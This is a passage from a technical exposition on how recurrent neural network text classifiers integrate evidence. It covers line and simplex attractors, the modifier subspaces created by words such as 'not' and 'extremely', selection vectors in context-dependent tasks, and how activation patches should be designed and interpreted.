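Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. Accuracy on the Stanford data fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. They conclude that the final state gives too much weight to the end of the text, and report that a classifier using the average state over the whole text was far less affected. But a perfect integrator could produce the same results, because one strong word can outweigh the total of a short sentence, a longer review needs more of them, and a late word hardly affects the average because it enters only the last few states. Putting "Wonderful" at the beginning would distinguish the two explanations, since an integrator would give it the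 same weight there while a network that mainly tracks recent text would give it less.

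## Negation and emphasis in sentiment classifiers

"Not good" is unfavourable and "extremely good" is better than "good", but an integrator gives "good" the same value wherever it occurs. The linear approximation around a line attractor has this limitation because, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues note, it makes the effect of each word independent of all the others. Gated networks nevertheless handle such phrases. The GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp reviews correctly scores "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." well below the same review without the negations. It loses roughly 4% of accuracy on shuffled reviews, which suggests how much it gains from word order.

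"How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis" reports that "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state off the line, and that the next words have a different effect while it is there. Two states with the same line coordinate can therefore respond differently to the same word. This means the component off the line can't be ignored, because the present position on the line and the next input don't determine the next position.

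### A toy language with two modifiers

To study the effect in isolation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language. Its ordinary words have the values $-2, -1, 0, 1$ and $2$, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". An intensifier ("extremely") doubles the value of the next word, and a negator ("not") reverses the sign of the next four. Each text was 50 words chosen at random, except that "not" never recurred within four words and "extremely" never directly followed itself. They trained a GRU to output the running total after every word, so the correct output after "not the the good" is $-1$. A real classifier, by contrast, gets only one label per review.

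The trained network has a line attractor with one eigenvalue close to 1. Ordinary words move the state along the line and modifiers push it off. The deflection lasts exactly as long as the modifier applies, which is one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". At nearby fixed points, "extremely" mainly excites a single mode of the Jacobian that decays very fast, and "not" excites a pair of modes that oscillate.

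They then removed individual modes from the state just after a modifier and measured the output after the next ordinary word. Removing the fast mode nearly eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair did the same for "not", even with neutral words between "not" and "bad". This is direct causal evidence that activity off the line changes the value of later words.

It is less clear whether the edit left the total unchanged, because the published description fits two procedures. Subtracting a mode along its right eigenvector doesn't change the line coordinate, but subtracting it along its left eigenvector can.

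### Finding modifier words in real reviews

Real reviews have no list of modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for words that change how the network responds to the next input. They started from a state $h^*$ on the line, fed in a candidate word to reach $h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$, and computed the change in the input Jacobian:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}.$$

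They measured its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A small minority of the 10,000 most common words had much larger values than the rest. They counted every word above 0.1 as a modifier; this threshold was arbitrary, but the choice made little difference to the results. The list includes "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Since "worst" is also negative in its own right, a high-level model has to let one word both change the total and modify what follows.

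The norm covers every possible input and every unit, including changes that never reach the output. To see what a modifier does to sentiment, they computed its "barcode", which has one entry for each probe word $x$:

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}}\, x.$$

A modifier's barcode has one entry for each probe word $x$, which is the extra change in the output that $x$ causes because it follows the modifier. The probe words were the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words according to a bag-of-words classifier. The entries for "the" are all close to zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" has the opposite effect.

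A barcode adds to a word's ordinary value, $v(x)$. The barcode would have to equal $v(x)$ to double that value exactly, or $-2v(x)$ to reverse its sign exactly, but a trained network need not use the same factor for every word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo point out that linguistic research also finds negation closer to an added shift than to multiplication.

Barcodes use the readout weights $w$, so they measure the immediate change in output. In the linear approximation, the lasting change in the total is $\ell_1^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}}x$, where $\ell_1$, the left eigenvector of the slow mode, replaces $w$. The two can differ considerably in this GRU because part of a word's initial effect on the output fades over the following 50 words. A barcode computed with $\ell_1$ would better predict the effect of a position patch.

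### The modifier subspace

In a principal component analysis of the states reached after all these modifier words, restricted to directions perpendicular to the line, two components explain 96.2% of the variance. Intensifiers lie on one side of the plane spanned by these components and negators on the other. The plane does not show up in the first two principal components of the full hidden state, so an analysis that kept only those two would miss it.

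When padding (empty filler tokens) follows "not" or "extremely", the state returns to the line in 5 to 10 steps. The average time constants are 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. Exponential decay at these rates leaves 15% and 31% of the deflection from the line after five tokens, and 2% and 10% after ten. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say at one point that the effects last for tens of tokens, which seems too long because even the slower component would fall to 1% after twenty.

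The two components have similar barcodes and differ mainly in how fast they fade, but some words are exceptions. "Stars" responds strongly to the first component but not to the second, and "zero" and "five", which often come directly before "stars" in reviews, excite only the first. The network can thus make a modifier's effect brief when the word it modifies usually comes next.

To test whether the network needs these directions, they removed the hidden state's component in the modifier subspace at every step, this time using three dimensions. The network then followed almost the same trajectory for a plain review, one with negations and one with intensifiers, but it still accumulated sentiment as usual. Accuracy across the test set fell about as much as it does when the words are in random order. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

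The random subspace is a lenient control. The hidden state has at least 194 dimensions, so three random directions contain less than 2% of its variance on average. A stricter control would use three directions with as much variance as the modifier subspace. But the plain review was not disturbed, and general damage to the network would probably have disturbed it too.

Projecting out the modifier subspace might also have changed the total, because a direction at right angles to the line can still contribute to the line coordinate, as the second unit did in the two-unit example. The plain review still followed its normal trajectory, which suggests that any such change was small.

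The LSTM behaves much like the GRU, but the vanilla RNN has no clear modifier subspace. It responds to "awful" and "not awful" almost identically, and shuffling the words does not hurt its accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect the reason is that vanilla RNNs are hard to train, since they could in principle implement the same mechanism.

### Beginnings and ends of reviews

Even without modifier words, the first words of a review count for more than the same words in the middle. This is because the GRU's initial state, which is learned along with the weights, lies far from the line and has a barcode similar to that of "extremely". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the initial state's component in the modifier plane, accuracy fell by 0.17% on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23% on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing its component in a random plane made no difference.

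The last words also get extra weight, but for a different reason. A positive or negative word first changes the output by more than its lasting value, and the excess fades over about 50 tokens, so it has no time to fade when the word is at the end of a review. Two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens produce most of this excess. Adding 50 padding tokens to every review lets the excess disappear, which lowered test accuracy by 0.05% (20 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.2% (1,000 reviews). The training result is more convincing, because 20 reviews out of some 40,000 is a very small difference.

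Extra weight at the beginning of a review means that the same words in a different order can lead to different positions on the line. The excess at the end affects the output directly, without changing the effect of later words. Patching only the position leaves the target's excess in place, while swapping the whole hidden state brings in the source's excess. If more than 50 words follow the patch, this difference has largely disappeared by the end of the review.

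### Patching a total just after "not"

The rules of the toy language imply what a position patch should do during a negation. The numbers below are predictions derived from those rules, not reported results.

Suppose the target run has a total of 2 and has just read "not", while the source run has a total of 5 in a neutral context. After the edit, the target run continues with "good", which is worth 1. A bare integrator stores only the total, whereas one with a context variable also stores whether a negation is in force.

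| Edit to the target run | Bare integrator, after "good" | Integrator with context, after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Position patch: total becomes 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Context patch: negation removed, total stays 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole state from the source | 6 | 6 |

The position patch separates the two models because it leaves the off-line component unchanged. The target still has the deflection that "not" caused, so "good" lowers the new total from 5 to 4. Swapping the whole state also replaces this deflection with the source's neutral context, and both models then predict 6, so a successful swap in this direction would not show whether the bare integrator is right. The opposite swap would, because after the state following "not" is copied into the neutral run, "good" should lead to 1, while the bare integrator predicts 3.

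The error is also permanent, even though the negation's effect ends after four words. Both models add later words in the same way, so the difference of 2 that "good" introduced remains on the line.

The fourth of the five predictions for a position patch, that histories with equal totals are interchangeable, fails. Two runs can both be at position 2, one just after "not" and the other in a neutral context. A position patch between them should do nothing, because their positions are equal. However, swapping their entire hidden states should change the result after "good" from 1 to 3 in the run with "not" and from 3 to 1 in the neutral run.

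The third prediction, that patched and unpatched runs move in parallel, can hold even when the integrator leaves out a variable. In the table, the position patch raises the total after "good" from 1 to 4, a difference of 3, which is also the difference between 5 and 2. The bare integrator predicts this difference correctly even though it gets both totals wrong. An experimenter who plotted only the change caused by each patch could therefore find a perfect slope of 1 and not notice the missing variable. Comparing the patched output itself with the integrator's prediction would reveal it, as would exchanging whole states between runs with equal totals.

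### Adding a context variable

One way to repair the integrator is to add a second number $C_t$, which modifiers set and which then fades:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v(x_t) + C_{t-1}\,u(x_t), \qquad C_t = \kappa\, C_{t-1} + m(x_t).$$

Here $u(x)$ is how strongly context affects word $x$, $m(x)$ is how much $x$ changes the context, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $C_0$ to a value that emphasises opening words also accounts for their extra weight. Counting networks need a similar extra variable, Phase, which determines whether the next item raises or lowers the count.

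Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the GRU's input Jacobian with an equation in which each context term multiplies a fixed matrix by the state's displacement in one modifier direction. One term captured 83% of the variation across modifier words, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. They also added the exponentially decaying effects of 400 modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier. The IMDB networks in this comparison were more accurate than those in the 2019 study.

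| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that scale the ordinary word values | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have word values of their own | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| The same, plus effects of beginnings and ends | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full version recovers 91% of the GRU's advantage over the plain bag of words. Modifiers with their own word values recover 81% even without the effects of beginnings and ends, but modifiers that only scale the ordinary values recover 52%. This favours a separate $u(x)$ over a context variable that, as in the toy language, multiplies every word by the same factor. On IMDB the full version beats the GRU but recovers only 60% of the LSTM's advantage, so the figure of over 90% should not be generalised. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence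 that the models share a mechanism.

Swaps in transformers offer some support for treating negation as a separate variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Their high-level model has one variable for whether the changed word implies its replacement and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found an alignment for both variables with an IIA of 1.00. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find in *How Language Models Process Negation* that two other transformers mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppress the concept it negates. A recurrent network, by contrast, has to carry the negation forward in the same hidden state as its running sentiment total.

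Because the two variables share a state, it is important to check that they work independently. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo held the starting position on the line constant when they computed the changes in the input Jacobian. The toy network tracks long texts correctly, so "not" must work at many totals, but the deflection might point in a somewhat different direction at each one. If so, a position patch that moved the state from 2 to 5 would combine a total of 5 with a deflection suited to 2.

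A recent result on language models shows that this worry is realistic. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied two models that judge whether a claim is true, false or undetermined given an assumption. They used DAS to look for a subspace that encodes whether the two sentences agree in polarity (both affirmative or both negative). When the source and target prompts each paired an assumption and a claim about the same event, swapping in the opposite value reversed the answer in over 99% of cases, and swapping in the same value preserved it in 85% to 98%. They then used source prompts in which the assumption and the claim described different events. The opposite value still reversed the answer in over 99% of cases, but the same value now preserved it in at most 13.5%. The swap therefore reversed the answer almost regardless of the value swapped in,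 and only the same-value swaps revealed this. A test of the context variable in a recurrent classifier should likewise swap deflections between runs at different totals and include pairs in which both runs are under the same modifier.

If the variables pass that test, one short-lived context variable is enough to repair the model for the patch worked out above. The whole toy language would need more than one, because "extremely" and "not" last for different numbers of words and can apply at the same time. For the Yelp GRU, one variable is a good first approximation, but a second is worth adding because the two modifier components fade at different rates.

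## Planes and higher-dimensional attractors in text classifiers

A two-class sentiment classifier can work with one running total, because any evidence for "positive" is also evidence against "negative". With three or more classes, one total is usually not enough. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, studied what replaces the line attractor in these classifiers. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and update gate RNNs on news articles, encyclopedia abstracts, star ratings and comments labelled with emotions. They then searched for approximate fixed points, as in the binary case, and found that these formed planes or other low-dimensional shapes, although the hidden states had 256 or more dimensions. The dimension of the shape depends on the number of classes and how they are related.

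### One dimension fewer than the number of classes

Aitken and colleagues began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label is the class whose word occurs most often. In a GRU trained on three classes, two principal components explain more than 97% of the variance in the hidden state, and the states fill an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moves the state towards its class's corner by roughly the same amount wherever the state is, while the neutral word hardly moves it. The readout vectors, one per class, point to the corners. For $N$ classes, with $N$ up to ten, $N-1$ dimensions explain more than 95% of the variance, and the states fill a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three.

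Real text produces a similar but less symmetrical geometry. In networks trained on three of the four topics in AG News, a collection of news descriptions averaging 35 words, the fixed points again form a triangle. The word "football" moves the state far towards the sports corner, while most words barely move it. Two modes of the Jacobian last about as long as a document, and nearly all the others fade within a few tokens. With all four topics, the fixed points form a tetrahedron in the GRU and the LSTM but a flat square in the update gate RNN.

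Word counts predict most of this before any training. Aitken and colleagues count how often each word occurs in each class, which gives every word a vector with one entry per class. A singular value decomposition then shows how many directions are needed to describe these vectors. For the three news topics, two directions are enough, and the classes are arranged in the resulting plane in the same way as the readout vectors.

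Correlations between topics probably explain the square as well. In a bag-of-words classifier for the four topics, words that count for sports tend to count against business (a correlation of $-0.81$) and, less strongly, against science and technology ($-0.61$). Aitken and colleagues increased the training penalty on large weights until the tetrahedron collapsed into a square in all three architectures. Sports was opposite business in 26 of 30 networks and opposite science and technology in the other four.

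A square attractor keeps less information than a tetrahedral one. If sports and business are at opposite corners of the square, three sports words and three business words cancel out and leave the state in the centre, where it would be without any evidence. In a tetrahedron, the same words would leave the state between the sports and business corners, away from the other two. An integrator for the square therefore needs to track only two totals, even though four classes have three independent score differences.

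### Why no class score can be patched alone

The natural high-level model for three topics has three counters, one per topic. The network's final layer explains why the attractor does not have three dimensions. It turns the scores $y_1, y_2, y_3$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1} + e^{y_2} + e^{y_3}},$$

which gives the same result if one adds the same amount to every score. Only score differences affect the answer, so training gives the network no reason to store the total amount of evidence.

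Write $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3)$ for the accumulated class scores. Removing their average leaves three numbers that sum to zero, which describe a position in a plane. One more word for class 1 changes the scores by $(1, 0, 0)$ and the position by

$$(1,0,0) - \left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac13,\,-\tfrac13\right).$$

Removing one word from each of the other two classes moves the state by exactly the same amount as adding one sports word, so the network cannot distinguish more evidence for sports from less evidence for both other classes.

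A single counter can't be patched because a run's position on the plane depends only on the differences between its scores. Suppose two source runs have the scores $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(6, 7, 5)$, and the target run has $(3, 4, 2)$. The two source runs have the same differences, so they are at the same position. Under the three-counter model, copying the first score from the first source gives $(1, 4, 2)$, so class 2 wins, while copying it from the second gives $(6, 4, 2)$, so class 1 wins. But a patch that copies from the plane inserts the same values in both cases, so at least one of these predictions must be wrong.

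Score differences are legitimate variables, but patching one requires choosing what else to hold fixed, because there are many ways to raise $s_1 - s_2$ by 1.

| Quantity held fixed | Change in the scores | Movement in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2 - s_3$ | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| $s_1 - s_3$ | (0, −1, 0) | (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) |
| $s_3$ minus the average of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | (1/2, −1/2, 0) |

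All three edits set the chosen difference correctly but affect class 3 differently. An experimenter who reports a patch of "sports minus business" should therefore also name the second coordinate. Replacing the whole position avoids having to choose a second coordinate, because it copies every difference at once.

Aitken and colleagues measured how words move the state, but they did not replace the state's position with one from another run. The effects of such patches in these classifiers are therefore still predictions.

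### Star ratings

Ratings from one to five stars would need four dimensions if the five classes were unrelated. But a word that is common in five-star reviews is usually fairly common in four-star reviews too, and two singular values explain more than 95% of the variation in the word counts. In a GRU trained on Yelp ratings, two dimensions also explain more than 98% of the variance in the hidden state. The hidden states of networks trained on Amazon reviews, or on only one-, three- and five-star reviews, also lie near a plane.

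Aitken and colleagues interpret the two dimensions roughly as sentiment and intensity. "Horrible" moves the state in a different direction from "poor", so repeating "poor" any number of times doesn't produce the same change as one "horrible". They then used this idea to build an artificial language in which each word has two values.

| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
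| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |
| neutral | 0 | 0 |

The totals $s$ (sentiment) and $i$ (intensity) determine the rating. A text gets three stars if $i$ is negative and larger in magnitude than $s$. Otherwise, the rating is good if $s$ is positive and bad if $s$ is negative, and it is extreme if $i$ is positive. One "awesome" and two "good"s both have a sentiment total of 2, but the "awesome" gets five stars and the two "good"s get four. Networks trained on this language closely resemble those trained on real ratings.

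A simpler language, with only "good", "bad" and a neutral word, was a worse match. In this language a single total determines the rating, yet the network's states lie on a curve that bends around the origin of a plane. This is probably because the readout in these artificial tasks has no constant term. On a straight line through the origin, such a readout could produce only two labels, one on each side, whereas a bend gives the middle ratings their own section of the curve. With three classes, most of the fixed points also lie on a bent line, so two principal components do not always mean two variables.

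There is better evidence that the second dimension matters for real ratings. As Aitken and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights, accuracy mostly fell gradually, but it dropped sharply when the plane collapsed into a line. But the penalty changes the whole network, so this is weaker evidence than a patch along the second dimension would be.

### Labels that do not exclude each other

A comment can express both admiration and approval, or neither, so the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, and evidence for one does not count against the other. In the artificial version of this task, each word raises or lowers one of two totals, and the hidden states fill a square. With three labels they fill a cube, and Aitken and colleagues expect an $N$-dimensional hypercube for $N$ labels.

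In this task it should be possible to patch each coordinate separately. Suppose the target has the totals $(2, -1)$ and the source has $(-3, 4)$. Replacing only the first total gives $(-3, -1)$, which should change the first label from yes to no and leave the second at no. Replacing only the second gives $(2, 4)$, which should make both labels yes. Patching one total should not change the other label's score at all, a check that is not possible with three exclusive classes.

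The direction of the patch still affects which label scores change. In the artificial language, words for different labels move the state in perpendicular directions. If a real classifier's two readout vectors had length 1 and were 60 degrees apart, a step of length 1 along the first would also raise the second label's score by 0.5. To change only one score, the patch has to move the state within the plane, perpendicular to the other label's readout vector.

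The evidence from real text is limited to a few labels. Aitken and colleagues used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments averaging 16 words. They kept the labels "admiration" and "approval" and resampled the comments so that all four combinations of the two labels were equally common. The trained networks had two slow modes, as predicted. With "annoyance" as a third label and no balancing, the fixed points were still largely two-dimensional, which they attribute to the small number of comments with several labels. Three scores can't vary independently in an exactly flat plane, so patching the three labels separately would fail.

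### A plane does not come with axes

Sentiment $s$ and intensity $i$ are one of many pairs of variables that can describe star ratings. Another pair is "praise", $P = i + s$, and "complaint", $Q = i - s$. These two totals contain the same information, and each word still adds a fixed amount to both. The rule for three stars becomes simpler, requiring only that $P$ and $Q$ are both negative.

The two descriptions lead to different patches. Suppose the target text is "good good good", which has $s = 3$ and $i = -1.5$ and gets four stars, and the source text is "awful", which has $s = -2$ and $i = 1$.

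| Patch from the source | $s$ afterwards | $i$ afterwards | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1.5 | four stars |
| Sentiment only | −2 | −1.5 | two stars |
| Praise only | 1.75 | −2.75 | three stars |
| Both totals | −2 | 1 | one star |

A network that tracks the position perfectly would produce all of these ratings. An experimenter who tested only sentiment and intensity could get a perfect score and conclude that these are the network's variables, and another could do the same with praise and complaint. DAS could find an alignment for either pair.

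The same ambiguity appears in the formula for the patch. Let the columns of $U$ be the right eigenvectors of the two slow modes and the columns of $V$ the left ones. Replacing the whole position gives

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + U V^\top\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}).$$

Any invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $M$ defines new coordinates, with $M V^\top$ to read them and $U M^{-1}$ to write them. Since $U M^{-1} M V^\top = U V^\top$, the choice of $M$ does not affect the full patch, but it does affect a patch of a single coordinate. If the two eigenvalues are equal and there are two linearly independent eigenvectors, every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, so the dynamics do not determine the axes either.

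Separate outputs can determine which pair of axes to use, as in the multi-label case. Input statistics can also help. If each word affects only one of two totals, words move the state along two lines, which are natural axes. With three exclusive classes, words move the state along three lines, and there is no clear reason to choose any two of them. In the artificial rating language, "okay" changes only intensity, but no word changes only sentiment. If all six words are equally common, sentiment and intensity are uncorrelated across words, but praise and complaint are correlated. This is a weak reason to prefer sentiment and intensity as axes, because many other pairs are also uncorrelated.

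A further test could use words that modify others. If "extremely" changed how much later words add to intensity but not to sentiment, the network itself would process the two differently. Some networks with a lower weight penalty lose accuracy when Aitken and colleagues shuffle the words, so these networks use context, but how that context acts within the plane is unknown.

### Networks that compute several integrals

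The axes are easier to identify when the task specifies them. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2021) trained ungated networks, typically with 1,000 units, to integrate $D$ input signals at once, with a separate output for each integral. Each integral is a decaying sum that loses a fraction $1 - \gamma_c$ of its value per step.

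For networks of linear units, they derive conditions under which the integrals do not interfere. The hidden state is then

$$h_t = \sum_{c=1}^{D} y_{c,t}\, g_c,$$

where $y_{c,t}$ is the value of integral $c$ and $g_c$ is its direction. Output $c$ responds to $g_c$ and to none of the other directions. It follows that adding $(y_c^{\text{source}} - y_c^{\text{target}})\,g_c$ to the target state changes output $c$ to the source's value and leaves the other outputs alone. The change then fades at that integral's own rate. If the rates differ, they also reveal the axes, because each $g_c$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\gamma_c$.

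In networks of rectified linear units, whose activity cannot be negative, the simple formula holds for the units' summed inputs before rectification, which Fanthomme and Monasson call currents. When the networks compute two integrals, the part of the currents outside the best-fitting plane averages 1.3% of the part inside it. The plane fits less well for networks of sigmoidal units trained in the same way, where the figure is 33%.

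The coordinates along the main singular vectors of the weight matrix are linear mixtures of the integrals. If they were $y_1 + y_2$ and $y_1 - y_2$, for example, replacing the first coordinate alone would change both outputs. Fanthomme and Monasson know the true integrals and can fit the mixture, so they could undo it before patching.

Copying the activity of a group of units would not normally isolate one integral, because most units respond to all of them. But if each signal enters and leaves the network through its own group of units, training produces a separate population for each integral, and copying one population should change only its integral. If only the inputs or only the outputs have separate groups, units again respond to a mix of integrals. The expected effects of all these patches follow from the equations, and Fanthomme and Monasson report no swap of hidden states in their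 main text.

### Intent detection

An intent detector decides what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) tested whether the simplex rule extends to this task. Their dataset, SNIPS, has seven equally common intents, so the rule predicts six dimensions. The networks used different numbers of dimensions depending on their type and size, sometimes fewer than six without a loss of accuracy. Their extended version, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), gives examples with 20 units, in which a GRU and a vanilla RNN need four dimensions and an LSTM needs five.

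The fixed points differ even more from the simplex. Four smaller networks, with 10 or 16 units, have three to five separate stable points, along with saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. One GRU has only three stable points for seven intents. If the search found every attractor, that network would lose most of the distinctions between intents when run long enough without input. It would then not be an integrator, and the position where its state settles would be useless as a coordinate for a patch. A patch could still work over the length of a sentence if the state drifts slowly enough.

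Part of the contrast may come from the search criteria. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues keep only points where the state moves by less than about 0.00014 per step. For the news-topic triangle, Aitken and colleagues count a point as slow if its speed is at most a tenth of the inverse document length, or about 0.003. A region with speeds between these limits would look like a continuous plane under the looser criterion and a few isolated points under the stricter one.

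The 2026 paper also covers ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which almost 74% of the sentences have the same intent. For the 16 intents analysed, the simplex rule predicts 15 dimensions, but a 64-unit GRU needs nine. Most rare intents share one crowded region. Enquiries about flight numbers form a fairly distinct cluster, but the network classifies only two of the eight test examples correctly, and the readout vector for this intent points well away from the cluster's centre.

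Neither paper on intent detection tests the effect of moving or replacing a hidden state. In such a test on enquiries about flight numbers, researchers would have to predict the network's answer rather than the correct one. Copying the final state of a misclassified enquiry into another run would reproduce the mistake, even though the state's position identifies the intent fairly well.

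## Networks trained on context-dependent decisions

In the sentiment classifiers, a word such as "not" briefly changes how much the next words add to the total. Neuroscientists have studied a stronger form of this context dependence, in which a cue determines which of two streams of evidence counts for a whole trial. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaque monkeys to judge either the direction of motion or the prevailing colour of moving red and green dots, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Recordings suggested that the irrelevant evidence still reached the prefrontal cortex. Strong irrelevant motion displaced the neural activity there further than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices.

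To find a mechanism that could explain this, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit receives a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context inputs, one of which is on. A single weighted sum of the units' activities has to reach $+1$ at the end of the stimulus if the relevant evidence favours the first choice, and $-1$ if it favours the second. The output of the trained network is essentially a running total of the relevant stream that stops at a bound, and the irrelevant stream has no effect on it. The matching integrator is

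$$S_t = S_{t-1} + C\,m_t + (1-C)\,c_t,$$

where $m_t$ and $c_t$ are the motion and colour evidence and $C$ is 1 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context.

With the sensory inputs off, the network's approximate fixed points form two lines, one for each context. The lines never exist at the same time, because each depends on its own context input. They run in nearly the same direction but lie in different parts of the state space. Each line has a stable fixed point at each end, with an output of $+1$ at one and $-1$ at the other.

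### The selection vector

Mante and colleagues placed the network at one of these fixed points, gave it a one-millisecond motion or colour pulse, and tracked its state. Both kinds of pulse initially moved the state a considerable distance along the line. In the motion context, the state then moved further in the same direction after a motion pulse, but returned to about where it had started after a colour pulse. In the colour context, the reverse happened. The initial displacement along the line therefore doesn't predict how much of an input the network integrates.

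The left eigenvector of the slow mode, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, predicts how far an input will lastingly move the network's state along the line attractor. In the trained network, this vector is at right angles to the irrelevant input, so that input causes no lasting change in position. The line points in much the same direction in both contexts, but the selection vector turns when the context changes.

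In a linear example with state $(x, p, q)$, $x$ is the position along the line, and $p$ and $q$ are displacements caused by motion and colour. A motion pulse adds $(0.5, 1, 0)$ to the state and a colour pulse adds $(0.5, 0, 1)$. At each step $p$ and $q$ halve, while $x$ changes by $0.25p - 0.25q$ in the motion context and by $-0.25p + 0.25q$ in the colour context. The selection vector is then $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ in the motion context and $(1, -0.5, 0.5)$ in the colour context.

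| Context | Pulse | $x$ at once | $x$ after one step | $x$ after two steps | $x$ after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Motion | Colour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Colour | Motion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

If a colour pulse arrives at every step in the motion context, the state approaches $(1, 0, 2)$ and stays there until the colour stops, then returns to its starting point. The displacement is large, but the line coordinate is still 0. An output that read only $x$ would be wrong during the pulses. A readout with weights $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$ would cancel the displacement in both contexts.

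The context can turn the selection vector without changing any weights because the units are non-linear. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* linearises networks of this kind around a slow point in each context. If $x$ now stands for the vector of the units' summed inputs and $W$ for the recurrent weights, small changes follow

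$$\tau\,\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} \approx (-I + W G)\,\Delta x,$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each unit's response curve. For the commonly used tanh curve, the slope is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2. A context input moves the units to different points on their curves, which changes $G$ and therefore the eigenvectors. The low-rank study itself works with the units' responses instead of their summed inputs. Both descriptions give the same lasting effect of an input, but their selection vectors differ, so a patch must take its reading and writing vectors from the same description.

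### A patch within one context

Within one context, the position patch has the same form as before, with the selection vector as the left eigenvector. But here, a patch with the wrong reading vector makes the irrelevant evidence count toward the decision.

Suppose the target run is in the motion context with a total of 0, and a colour pulse has just arrived, so its state is $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The source run rests at $(2, 0, 0)$. Replacing $x$ alone gives $(2, 0, 1)$, and the run settles at 1.5. With a colour pulse of the opposite sign, it settles at 2.5 after the same edit. An experimenter might conclude that the network subtracts colour evidence in the motion context, but the edit caused the effect. The position patch adds 2 to $x$ in both cases, and the run settles at 2.

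Neuroscientists usually find a "choice axis" by regressing neural activity on the choice. Mante and colleagues did the same with their network, where they could compare the result with the true directions. The choice axis closely matched the direction of the line in both contexts. It is therefore a good direction for moving the state, but not for measuring the total.

Mante and colleagues' pulse experiment tests part of what a patch should do, because it sets the position directly. States started at points along the line returned to it after a pulse, and the selection vector pointed in nearly the same direction at every point. Later evidence should therefore add about as much to a patched total as to the original one, except near the ends, where the total stops growing. But the experiment didn't transfer a position between two runs or compare the final outputs with those of an integrator.

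### A patch between contexts

The integrator has a single total $S$, whichever stream feeds it. It should therefore be possible to take the total from a colour run and install it in a motion run, which would then add motion evidence to it. Since the lines lie in different places, the patch has to measure each state relative to its own line:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + r_M\Big[\ell_C^\top\big(h_{\text{source}} - h_C^*\big) - \ell_M^\top\big(h_{\text{target}} - h_M^*\big)\Big].$$

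Here $\ell_C$ and $\ell_M$ are the two selection vectors, $r_M$ is the direction of the motion line, and $h_C^*$ and $h_M^*$ are the points on the two lines where the resting output is 0. The scales must also agree, and the resting output provides a common unit because both lines run from $-1$ to $+1$ and have the same readout.

The translation from network to integrator must therefore depend on both the hidden state and the context input. In the three-coordinate example, the state $(2.5, 1, 0)$ stands for a total of 2 in the colour context and 3 in the motion context. Copying this whole state from a colour run into a motion run would count as evidence a motion pulse that the colour run would have discarded, and the motion run would settle at 3.

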